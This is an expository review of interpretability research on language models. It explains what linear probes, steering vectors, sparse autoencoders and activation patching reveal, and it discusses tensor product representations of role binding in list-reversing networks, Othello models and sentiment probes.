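# Which Properties of Language Model Representations Are Linearly Readable, and Which Relational Structures Are Not

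## What it means to read a property from a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long vectors of numbers, called activations. Much of the research on how these models work is about what information those vectors carry. The simplest tools for finding out are linear. A researcher takes a weighted sum of the numbers and checks whether the total tracks something about the text. This works very well for some properties, such as whether a film review is enthusiastic or hostile. Researchers disagree about whether a weighted sum can also recover structure, such as who did what to whom.

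The sentences "the tiger punched the panther" and "the panther punched the tiger" contain the same words but describe opposite events. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to introduce the thematic roles of agent, which performs the action, and patient, which undergoes it. When a sentence about kicking mentions a boy and a ball, common sense is enough to identify the boy as the agent. A tiger and a panther are equally likely to punch each other, so only the grammar shows which one is the agent.

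### How a transformer processes a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 and 32 in the same two models). Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector already there. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, and leaving out a normalisation step, layer l does this:

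x_mid = x_l + attention(x_l)

x_(l+1) = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The running total x is the residual stream, and every token has its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. The paper also points out that its coordinates are arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole space and the weight matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no general reason to expect any single number in the vector to mean anything alone, and researchers look instead for meaningful directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers.

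The feed-forward block processes each token separately. Each attention block has several heads, and only these heads move information between tokens. For tokens i and j, a head computes a score x_i · W x_j, where W is a learned matrix. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one, then adds a weighted sum of linearly transformed token vectors to token i's vector. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors separately but not in both together. A transformer therefore already compares tokens with an operation more expressive than any that a linear classifier can apply to a single token's vector.

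### Where in the sentence to look

In a left-to-right language model, a mask stops each token from receiving information from later tokens. The sentences "the tiger punched the panther" and "the tiger was punched by the panther" are identical up to the word "tiger", so the activations at "tiger" are identical at every layer. Because the tiger is the agent in the first sentence and the patient in the second, no method, linear or otherwise, could read its role from those activations.

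Denning and colleagues took activations at the full stop for the three left-to-right models they studied. For BERT, an older model in which attention runs in both directions, they used a special summary token at the start of the input. They also tried averaging over all the tokens, which gave qualitatively similar results.

The usual rationale for this choice, given in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), is that the last position is the natural place for any computation that needs the whole input, because attention can reach all of it only from there. Attention heads can bring the information about who punched whom to the full stop, but they need not, and training does little to encourage it if the next word does not depend on that information. The information may stay at "panther". It may also lie in how two tokens' vectors relate to each other,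 a possibility that Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) discuss at length in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. A null result at the full stop therefore does not show that the information is missing elsewhere.

### A property of a text and a relation inside it

Being positive or negative is a property of a review as a whole, and a direction suits it well. Wattenberg and Viégas write the standard picture as a sum,

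x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

in which each v is the direction for one feature and each a says how strongly that feature is present. If the directions are nearly at right angles and only a few features are active at a time, the inner product of x with vᵢ gives back aᵢ approximately. This still works when there are more features than dimensions, a situation that researchers call superposition.

A plain sum of vectors does not record order, however. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same total whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. Something else has to record which filler (the duck) goes with which role (the animal on top). Researchers call this binding, and they have proposed many vector codes for it, including tensor product representations.

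It may seem that one can get round the problem by turning the relation into a yes-or-no label, "is the tiger the agent?", and training a classifier on that. How much such a classifier would prove depends on the sentences:

| Sentence | First animal | Voice | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther | tiger | active | tiger |
| The panther punched the tiger | panther | active | panther |
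| The tiger was punched by the panther | tiger | passive | panther |
| The panther was punched by the tiger | panther | passive | tiger |

With only the first two sentences, the agent is always the first animal, so a classifier that used only word order would score 100%. With all four, the answer depends on word order and voice jointly, and no weighted sum of those two facts classifies every sentence correctly. Whatever the weights and constant, the scores of the two sentences where the tiger is the agent add up to the same total as the scores of the two where it is not, so the first two cannot both lie above the threshold while the others lie below it. A linear classifier can therefore succeed only if the model has already combined the two facts and encoded the result in the activation, which is what the test is meant to find out.

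### Four tools

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on the activations of a frozen language model. It computes w·x + b and, for a two-way label, predicts yes when the result is above zero. Researchers use it to test whether a property is linearly readable at a given layer and token, meaning that a linear map plus a constant recovers the property on inputs that were not used to fit the probe. The test needs new inputs because in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 points, whatever their labels. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, explain that Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 because a powerful probe may score well by learning the task itself, which reveals little about the model. They also cite White and colleagues, who in 2021 recovered syntactic structure more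 accurately with a non-linear probe than with comparable linear ones, so a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is absent.

A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, to test whether doing so changes the output. They usually compute it as the mean activation over prompts that show some behaviour minus the mean over prompts that show the opposite, then scale it by a chosen strength. Zhang and colleagues note that this method assumes the concept has a direction. If that direction overlaps with those of other concepts, steering has side effects.

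Probes and steering vectors start from a concept the researcher has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without a concept chosen in advance. This small network learns, without labels, to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the directions in use. Researchers then examine what activates each direction and name it. The analysis misses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

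Activation patching tests whether the output depends on the activations at a particular location. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes running the model on a "corrupted" input, replacing the activations at one layer with those from a "clean" run, and checking whether the clean behaviour returns. For example, if a prompt ends "The panther punched the tiger. The one who threw the punch was the", one could copy in activations from the prompt with the animals swapped, one location at a time, until the model's answer changes from "panther" to "tiger". Patching does not require the information to have a linear form. It takes a lot of compute because every location needs its own run, and it can introduce artefacts, but Zhang and colleagues' comparison rates its causal evidence as strong and that from probing as weak.

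### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of the justification for the first three tools comes from the linear representation hypothesis. The idea grew out of work on word vectors in 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Psychologists had already used the phrase in 1976, according to Lee and colleagues, for the different idea that people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) popularised the phrase in its current sense in machine learning, stating the hypothesis as "neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space". Google Scholar shows 2 new papers with the phrase in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

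Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two readings of the claim that networks represent features as directions. The weak reading is that networks represent some of their features this way, and the strong reading is that they represent all of them this way. Smith thought there was good evidence for the weak reading but called the strong one "much more speculative", because finding many linear features is little evidence about the features nobody has found. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that it would have been better to call the strong feature hypothesis wrong in the title.

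A single counterexample would refute the strong form, and Lee and colleagues list several candidates. Most papers rely on the weak form, which is almost impossible to refute because it claims only that some features are linear, so finding one that isn't doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues conclude that whether the hypothesis is true is not yet a well-defined question. A claim has to name the model, the location inside it, the feature and the data.

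Whether a property is linearly readable can depend on how the feature is defined and which data is used to test it. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on a small GPT model that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were 62 to 75% accurate. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone", trained on the same hidden states, reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The choice of data also mattered for GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, which solved 75% of one set of analogies of the king-and-queen type but under 30% of a larger set.

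The location matters for a more mathematical reason. A transformer's last step takes the inner product of the final activation, emb(x), with an output vector for each possible next word, unemb(y), and turns the results into probabilities. It follows that

log [ P(queen | x) / P(king | x) ] = emb(x) · ( unemb(queen) − unemb(king) )

At the final layer, the preference for "queen" over "king" is by construction a reading along a direction. The main theoretical results supporting the hypothesis build on this formula, and Lee and colleagues stress that these results cover only the final layer. Papers that cite the theorems to justify a probe at layer 15 go beyond what anyone has proved. Experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and the reason is an open problem. A result for one model also may not hold for another with different training data or a different architecture.

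### Forming a representation and using it

The definition that Lee and colleagues propose has two parts. Fix a model M, a location l, and a distribution D from which the inputs x come. Specify the feature by a function y(x) that gives the right answer for each input, a loss ℓ that scores mistakes, and a tolerance ε. Write emb(x) for the activation at l. The model has *formed* a linear representation of the feature at l over D if there are a matrix W and a constant b such that

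E [ ℓ( W emb(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε

where E is the average over inputs from D. For a yes-or-no feature one can count each mistake as 1 and each right answer as 0. The average loss is then one minus the accuracy, and ε = 0.05 demands 95% accuracy.

The second part concerns *use*. The model uses a representation that meets the first condition if an intervention that replaces the activation at l with an altered version produces the corresponding counterfactual change in the model's output.

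In the tiger and panther example, y(x) could be 1 when the tiger is the agent, and l could be the full stop at layer 15. If D contains only active sentences, meeting the first condition provides almost no evidence about roles, for the reason shown in the table above. The second condition requires the specific change that the intervention is supposed to produce. An intervention meant to swap the roles should make the model name the other animal as the one who threw the punch, and it fails the condition if the model only starts to ramble.

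A probe tests whether a property can be predicted from a model's activations, but many papers go on to conclude that the model uses that property. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for controlling it, and they suggest how this could happen. Suppose a layer adds to each token a transformed copy of the information at the previous token. Toxic content then appears along two directions, one for the current word and one for the previous word. A probe trained at the last token of a prompt, often a harmless function word, may find the previous-word direction, while the model's next word depends mostly on the current-word direction. They call this explanation speculative, but ordinary attention could implement the mechanism.

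The definition also allows the reverse case, in which a model names the right animal every time even though no linear map at the full stop recovers the agent. The information might be encoded non-linearly there or sit at other tokens. Patching could still show that the answer depends on the activations that hold it. The claim that the agent is linearly readable at the full stop would still be false, and a researcher who had only trained linear probes there would have missed the information.

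## What a sum of directions can express, in theory and in small networks

Adding up one vector per word loses the order of a sentence, just as it lost which animal was on top in the duck and capybara example. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use the pair "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". With the simplest possible numbers, let cats be (1, 0, 0), chase (0, 1, 0) and dogs (0, 0, 1):

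cats chase dogs = (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1)

dogs chase cats = (0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1)

Longer vectors don't help, because both sums contain the same three terms whatever values the vectors have. A more powerful classifier doesn't help either, because nothing that takes only the vector as input can distinguish two sentences with identical vectors. This is a more serious failure than the information being present in a non-linear form.

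Wattenberg and Viégas call this picture a "bag of features". McCoy and colleagues point out that it also fails outside ordinary sentences. For example, it can't distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" from "if Q, then P".

In Wattenberg and Viégas's summary, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks are intrinsically limited in their ability to express directed relations. A common reply is to present a vector code that records who did what to whom, such as the tensor product representation (TPR), which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987 and set out at length in 1990.

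### Multiplying each filler by its role

In a TPR, every filler has a vector and so does every role. To bind a filler f to a role r, one multiplies each entry of f by each entry of r, which gives a grid of numbers written f ⊗ r. The code for the whole sentence is the sum of these grids:

code = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Take two fillers, cat = (1, 0) and dog = (0, 1), and two roles, agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). The verb can stay out of the example because it is the same in both sentences. Writing each grid as a list, row by row, gives

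cat ⊗ agent = (1, 0, 0, 0)

cat ⊗ patient = (0, 1, 0, 0)

dog ⊗ agent = (0, 0, 1, 0)

dog ⊗ patient = (0, 0, 0, 1)

"The cat chases the dog" is therefore (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1), and "the dog chases the cat" is (0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0). We can test whether the cat is the agent with the weights (1, 0, 0, 0). They give 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the second, so a threshold of one half separates the two. A weighted sum is enough to read the agent from the code, even though building the code takes multiplication.

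One can also recover the filler itself, which is called unbinding. For this, the code is kept as a grid with one row per filler entry and one column per role entry. To recover the agent's filler, one multiplies the grid by a vector u whose inner product is 1 with the agent vector and 0 with the patient vector. This cancels everything bound to the patient role and leaves the agent's filler. The role vectors do not have to be at right angles. For example, if agent is (1, 0) and patient is (1, 1), then u = (1, −1) works. Such a u exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

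A trained network is unlikely to produce such tidy numbers, so McCoy and colleagues add a linear step, W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b, which stretches, rotates and shifts the code. A linear readout can undo this step if W does not collapse any direction that the readout needs. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives the resulting probe, which approximately inverts W, unbinds one role, and compares the result with each filler's vector. All three operations are linear, so they combine into a single matrix, and on this account a linear probe for the agent is an unbinding operation.

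### Adding the role, and the difference that tokens make

It would be simpler to add the role vector to the filler vector. If all the pairs share one vector, this loses the pairing:

(cat + agent) + (dog + patient) = (dog + agent) + (cat + patient)

With agent and patient added, the sum is still a bag of features. It shows that there is a cat, a dog, an agent and a patient, but not which animal has which role.

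However, a transformer has a separate vector for every token. Suppose the activation at "cat" is cat + agent and the activation at "dog" is dog + patient. The pairings are preserved because each is in its own vector, and a direction for "agent" picks out the cat's token and not the dog's. So a model can have an ordinary additive "agent" feature at the nouns and still fail a test that uses the activation at the full stop.

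Whether the pairing of nouns with roles survives at the full stop depends on how attention moves the information there. If one head copies both nouns with equal weight through the same matrix, the pairing is lost. But if one head copies from the agent through a matrix A and another copies from the patient through a different matrix B, the full stop receives A(cat) + B(dog), which generally differs from A(dog) + B(cat). Attention has then bound each noun to its role without any component computing a tensor product.

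### Questions about one role and questions about two

Under a tensor product representation (TPR), any linear score is a sum of separate contributions, one from each role-filler pair. This is enough to answer "Is the agent a cat?" It is also enough to answer "Is the agent an animal?", by giving every animal in the agent role the same weight, and "Is there a cat anywhere?", by giving weight to cat in both roles.

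It is not enough for "Do these two sentences have the same agent?" Suppose a classifier receives the codes of two sentences side by side, and each sentence has either a cat or a dog as its agent. Let p be what the first sentence contributes to the score, q what the second contributes, and b the constant. There are four cases:

| First agent | Second agent | Same? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | yes | p(cat) + q(cat) + b |
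| dog | dog | yes | p(dog) + q(dog) + b |
| cat | dog | no | p(cat) + q(dog) + b |
| dog | cat | no | p(dog) + q(cat) + b |

The two "yes" scores add up to p(cat) + p(dog) + q(cat) + q(dog) + 2b, and so do the two "no" scores. As with word order and voice, equal totals mean that no threshold separates the two groups, so at least one case must be wrong. Setting p(cat) = q(cat) = 1, p(dog) = q(dog) = 0 and b = −1.5 gets every case right except the pair of dogs.

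A researcher who saw that 75% might conclude that the model weakly encodes sameness, when the classifier has only learned to detect two cats. The problem remains with more nouns. If every noun is equally common in each position among the matching and the non-matching pairs, knowing one agent gives no information about the label, and a least-squares linear regression predicts the same value for every pair.

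A bilinear readout can compare the agents of two sentences by unbinding the agent from each and taking the inner product of the results, which is 1 for the same animal and 0 for different ones. Attention scores are bilinear, so a transformer could make this comparison and write the result into the residual stream as a linearly readable feature. The proof rules out a linear readout from the TPR alone, not from every activation in a trained network. Wattenberg and Viégas cite work from 2024 suggesting that networks compute exclusive-or combinations of features, which have the same four-case pattern.

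### What each code costs

Giving every possible sentence its own direction would avoid all of this. One could then answer any yes-or-no question about the sentence with a weighted sum that puts weight on every sentence for which the answer is yes. But this requires many directions. Zhang and McCoy built a set of English sentences from 5 verbs and 77 occupation nouns, each of which could be subject or object, for a total of 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645 sentences. Giving a vector to each word in each slot instead ("linguist as subject", "linguist as object") takes 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 vectors. A TPR needs 85, one for each of the 82 words and 3 roles.

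| Code | What has its own vector | Vectors needed | Extra vectors for a 78th noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-sentence | each sentence | 29,645 | 775 |
| Slot-and-word | each word in each slot | 159 | 2 |
| TPR | each word and each role | 85 | 1 |

The whole-sentence code also generalises badly, because weights fitted to some sentences provide no information about the rest. The slot-and-word code avoids this problem and, like a TPR, distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

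Zhang and McCoy reject slot-and-word features for natural language because the number of combinations "seems hopelessly large", and McCoy and colleagues make a similar argument. The objection is weak for 159 features but becomes stronger as the number of roles grows. With 50,000 words and 100 roles, a slot-and-word code would need 5 million vectors, while a TPR would need 50,100. But superposition lets a network store more features than it has dimensions, so we cannot tell which code a model uses from the number of features alone.

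The table counts the vectors a network must learn, not the width of the activation. The width of a TPR is the filler dimension times the role dimension, so if both vectors had 4,096 entries, the grid would have almost 17 million.

### Other ways to compose vectors

Wattenberg and Viégas sort the proposals in the literature into three broad classes: matrices, references across tokens, and tensors. They add that the classification doesn't cover every possibility.

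In matrix binding, a network represents the ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, where A and B are different fixed matrices, as the two attention heads in the example above did. If A and B are random rotations and the feature directions v₁, v₂, … are nearly at right angles, then the inner product with Avᵢ reads feature i of x, and the inner product with Bvᵢ reads feature i of y. Each concept then has two directions, which Wattenberg and Viégas call "echo" features. They expect a sparse autoencoder to list the two as if they were unrelated. For a fixed set of roles, matrix binding is similar to a TPR, because multiplying by a fixed role vector and then applying W is a linear operation on the filler, so each role amounts to a matrix of its own.

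In a reference across tokens, the relation is spread over two activations. In BERT, for example, the distance between two words in the sentence's parse tree is approximately the squared distance between their activations after a linear transformation. This squared distance contains products of entries from both tokens, so a linear readout of either token alone could not compute it. Other proposed references across tokens work like a pointer to a position in the text or an identification tag shared by two tokens. The tags could be nearly random from one text to the next, with only the match between them carrying meaning, in which case a probe for a fixed direction might find nothing.

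Tensor methods include the TPR and vector symbolic architectures, which compress the grid into a vector of ordinary length but allow only approximate recovery. Binding two arbitrary vectors this way can turn m feature directions into m² directions for pairs. Many pairs would be too rare for an unsupervised method to discover. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where each half is common enough to find but the combination may not be. They call features missed in this way "dark matter".

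It was unclear in 2024 whether real networks use tensor binding, because it does not obviously map onto deep learning architectures. A study of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, had mostly negative results, while a 2018 paper by McCoy and others had found signs of tensor binding in recurrent networks.

### Networks that copy and reverse lists

Small networks are useful for testing this because researchers can choose a task that requires information about token order. Zhang and McCoy generated 50,000 random sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20, and trained networks either to copy them or to reverse them. They used three kinds of recurrent network (a simple RNN, a GRU and an LSTM), which read a sequence one token at a time and update a running state. An encoder reads the sequence and passes its final state to a decoder, which produces the output. All six networks, one for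 each combination of network type and task, reached perfect accuracy, so the encoder's final state must contain every token and its position.

Zhang and McCoy then trained a separate model, built as a linearly transformed TPR, to imitate the frozen encoder's final state. When they gave the decoder this imitation instead of the real state, the decoder produced the correct output 99.97% of the time on average. The imitation accounted for about 94% of the variance in the real states.

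Linear probes on the same states, one for each position, did less well. These are the accuracies for the networks that reverse, where chance is about 5%:

| Network | Position 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | 65.9% | 70.6% | 75.4% | 87.1% | 98.9% | 100% |
| GRU | 58.7% | 85.8% | 91.5% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |

In the LSTM and GRU that reverse their input, the probes do worst on the tokens that the decoder outputs last, with position 6 coming out first and position 1 last. The decoder recovers the token at position 1 essentially every time, while a linear probe on the same state misses it about four times in ten, so the network holds and uses information that a trained linear probe only partly recovers. The GRU that copies its input shows a milder version of the opposite pattern, with probe accuracy of 100% at position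 1 and about 95% at positions 5 and 6.

It is also hard to reconcile with the theory, since linear unbinding should work on an exact TPR with independent roles. Zhang and McCoy built probes from the fitted TPR without training them, and these mostly had low accuracy at the same positions (57.3% for the GRU at position 1). The most likely reason is that the transformation W here maps a 64 × 64 grid (4,096 entries) to a 256-dimensional GRU state, so it can only be inverted approximately. The trained probes' scores are also not a firm upper limit on linear accuracy. For the LSTM at position 1, the constructed probe scored 75.6%, almost ten points above the trained one. The trained probe may not have reached the best linear solution, or the comparison may have been uneven, because the fitted TPR covered both parts of the LSTM's memory and the paper describes the probes as using only the hidden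 state.

McCoy and colleagues ran a broader version of the experiment. They trained four kinds of network (a feed-forward network, a GRU, a standard transformer and a "bottleneck" transformer) to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They included the bottleneck transformer, whose decoder sees only the vector at the first position, because a standard transformer can leave each letter at its own token, which makes the binding problem too easy. They trained ten networks for each of the twelve combinations of architecture and task, then fitted TPRs with five definitions of a role.

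Roles that count a letter's position from both ends worked best. With these roles, the decoder gave a fully correct output from the TPR's imitation more than 99% of the time on average in eleven of the twelve combinations, and 97.3% of the time for the bottleneck transformer that reverses. A TPR with a single role for all letters, which amounts to a bag of letters, did badly. It did well on a different task, sorting the letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. The number of parameters to fit doesn't alone explain success, because a scheme that defined a letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 possible roles and still did worse than the two-ended scheme with 21.

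They also edited the states. To turn the list Q, M, Z into Q, M, U, they subtracted the fitted vector for "Z in third place" and added the one for "U in third place". The decoder then almost always behaved as if it had received the new list.

The same paper extends the method to large language models. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the researchers replaced the activations for the variable part of the prompt, at every layer, with TPR imitations. Across six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's. Targeted edits, such as moving "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, had the intended effect about 90% of the time. Editing a word's own token was nearly enough to change which word filled a role, but local edits worked much less well for changing the role itself, which suggests that this model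 spreads information about structure over more tokens than information about word identity.

A good fit doesn't establish which roles a network uses, because McCoy and colleagues choose the roles by hand, and a TPR with richer roles can imitate a network that uses simpler ones. It also doesn't reveal which vector symbolic architecture the network uses, because all the major ones are special cases of a linearly transformed TPR. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the networks compute tensor products.

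### Othello: which disc is on which square

A board position is also a binding problem, with the 64 squares as roles and their contents as fillers. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. The input was only each game's list of moves, such as "D3, E3", and never the board itself. Othello discs change colour when trapped between two of the opponent's discs, so working out the position requires tracking these changes as well as who played where. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

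Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while non-linear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, switched to the "my stone" and "your stone" labels mentioned earlier, with "mine" meaning a disc of the player about to move. The accuracies at four of the model's layers were:

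| Probe and labels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 74.8% | 74.9% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 88.6% | 93.3% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 94.8% | 97.2% | 99% | 99.6% |

The four-case proof explains the gap. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Otherwise it is white. If the model encodes "mine" and whose turn it is as separate directions, no weighted sum of the two gives the right colour every time. A linear probe could still tell whether a square is empty. According to Li and colleagues, a probe that always predicted "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. Identifying every empty square and guessing the colour of the discs on the other 47% would give roughly 76% accuracy. The linear probes scored close to this, so they apparently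 detected occupancy well but colour hardly at all.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. They added the direction for "mine" or "yours" at a chosen square to the residual stream at every layer, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an intervention, the model averaged 2.72 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves. Adding the vector reduced this to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from the more complicated non-linear method. However, late in the game, the correct moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the correct board, so the model may have a shortcut for finding legal moves on crowded boards.

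*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer Othello model had a linear representation of the board but did not use it to choose the next move, whereas a model with four layers and one attention head per layer did use its linear representation.

Nanda and colleagues' probe consists of 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions. It does not encode that "D4 is mine" and "D4 is empty" concern the same square, or that "D4 is mine" and "E4 is mine" concern the same owner. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg looked for this shared structure in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026). Their probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each content (mine, yours or empty, which the paper calls "colour"), and a linear map from the activation to a binding matrix B. The score for a given content on a given square is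 r · Bf.

With 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for colours, this probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, against 98,304 for the separate linear probes. Its parts combine into 192 directions that closely match those found by independent training. This is more than ordinary compression, because accuracy fell to 85% when the researchers used a standard method to compress the linear probes to about the same number of parameters.

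High accuracy is still not enough to show that the structure comes from the model. In a control experiment, the researchers gave each combination of square and colour its own random vector, added up the 64 vectors for each board, and trained the same kind of probe on the totals. This probe also reached 99%, although the random code had no shared parts to find. The learned square vectors are better evidence. When the probe was trained on the real model, about 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch it on the board. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors, compared with 24% for the random code. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg claim only that the model's linear directions can be factored as a TPR, not that the model itself represents the board as one.

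### Whether a TPR contradicts the linear representation hypothesis

Zhang and McCoy describe the TPR as a more expressive alternative to the linear representation hypothesis. They say it "encapsulates" the hypothesis and accounts for things the hypothesis cannot, such as how one activation stores the positions of several items. Whether the TPR competes with the hypothesis depends on what counts as a feature.

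A network that reverses lists refutes the linear hypothesis if the features are words, because the hypothesis then predicts an unordered bag of words. But the hypothesis is only that models represent features as directions, so "cat as agent" can also be a feature. The example code (1, 0, 0, 1) is a sum of two such features, and a weighted sum reads each of them perfectly. The factored Othello probe also fits the hypothesis, because its score for any one square and colour is linear in the activation. On this reading, a TPR is a structured case of the linear hypothesis. It adds the claim that the directions are related, so that "cat as agent" and "cat as patient" are built from the same cat vector.

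Much of the evidence for that claim is also consistent with a code that has an unrelated direction for each pairing of slot and word. Zhang and McCoy found that differences between list encodings behave like the king-and-queen analogies. For example, the code for 2 1 7, minus the code for 3 1 0, plus the code for 3 5 0, lands near the code for 2 5 7. They derive this from the TPR, but it also follows from any code that adds one vector per pairing of slot and word, because the same terms cancel. The successful edits to letter lists are open to the same objection.

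McCoy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ran an experiment to address it. When fitting the TPR, they withheld certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, that the network under study had processed many times. The fitted TPR can predict the network's direction for "C in third place" from other examples if the network builds it from a vector for C and a vector for third place, but not if it is unrelated to the directions for other pairs. A TPR with no information about n withheld pairs could at best assign the n leftover letters to the n empty places at random, and would be right once in n! attempts, or one in six for three letters. The fitted TPRs clearly beat this for every combination of small network and task except the interleaving transformer. In GPT-OSS they beat it on every task but arithmetic.

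This is good evidence that most of these networks build their role-filler directions from shared parts, possibly alongside some unrelated ones. It counts against treating the directions as an unstructured list, but not against the claim that they are directions. The GRU and LSTM states are harder to reconcile with the linear hypothesis, because both trained and constructed linear probes failed to recover tokens that the decoder reproduced almost every time.

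## Probing for sentiment and other single properties

Probes for sentiment score highly in most language models that researchers have tried, but it is hard to tell what a high score means. This is the opposite of the difficulty with the list-reversing networks.

### How a probe study works

A probe study starts with a frozen model and a set of labelled texts, such as film reviews that people marked positive or negative. The researcher runs each text through the model and saves the activation a from a chosen layer, either at one token position or averaged over all the tokens.

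The most common probe is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P(positive | a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The difference-of-means probe needs no such optimisation:

d = (mean of a over positive texts) − (mean of a over negative texts)

It labels a text positive when d · a is above a threshold, for example the value halfway between the two means.

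The two methods can give different directions because the best weights for predicting a property do not always match the direction in which the model stores it. Suppose the first entry of a is s + n and the second is n, where s is +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, and n is a large number unrelated to sentiment that averages zero in both groups. Then d = (2, 0), and the score d · a = 2(s + n) consists mostly of n. Logistic regression can learn w = (1, −1), which gives exactly s. However, changing the sentiment of a text changes only the first entry, so sentiment lies along (1, 0), not along w.

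Real activations can contain a very large component unrelated to sentiment. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, studied two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. At the layers they chose, a single direction accounted for over 99% of the variation among emotionally neutral texts. They built a positive-minus-negative direction from texts labelled with emotions and compared it with a sentiment direction computed from tweets. In the smaller model, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.08, so they were nearly perpendicular. It rose to 0.72 when they removed the dominant neutral-text component from the emotion direction.

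The last step is to test the probe on new texts, preferably of a different kind. A probe trained on film reviews may have learned to treat "gripping" as praise, and testing it on more film reviews won't reveal this. Khan and colleagues used tweets to train classifiers that combined a model's own positive-or-negative score with measurements along eight emotion directions. Adding the emotion measurements raised accuracy on new tweets by 6.3 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. On Amazon reviews, the same classifiers gained 0.5 points for the smaller model and lost 0.3 for the larger one.

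### Controls

A probe can also score well by detecting something that merely correlates with the property. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, a small single-author study, Nabi (2026) tried to separate reasoning problems from factual questions using the activations of Qwen3-0.6B. In the first version of the dataset, prompt length alone identified the type of question about 96% of the time. After Nabi matched the lengths of the two groups, length alone scored 65%, while a difference-of-means probe still scored 99.75%. But a classifier that used only word frequencies, with no language model, scored 96%, so most of the probe's accuracy could be achieved from vocabulary alone.

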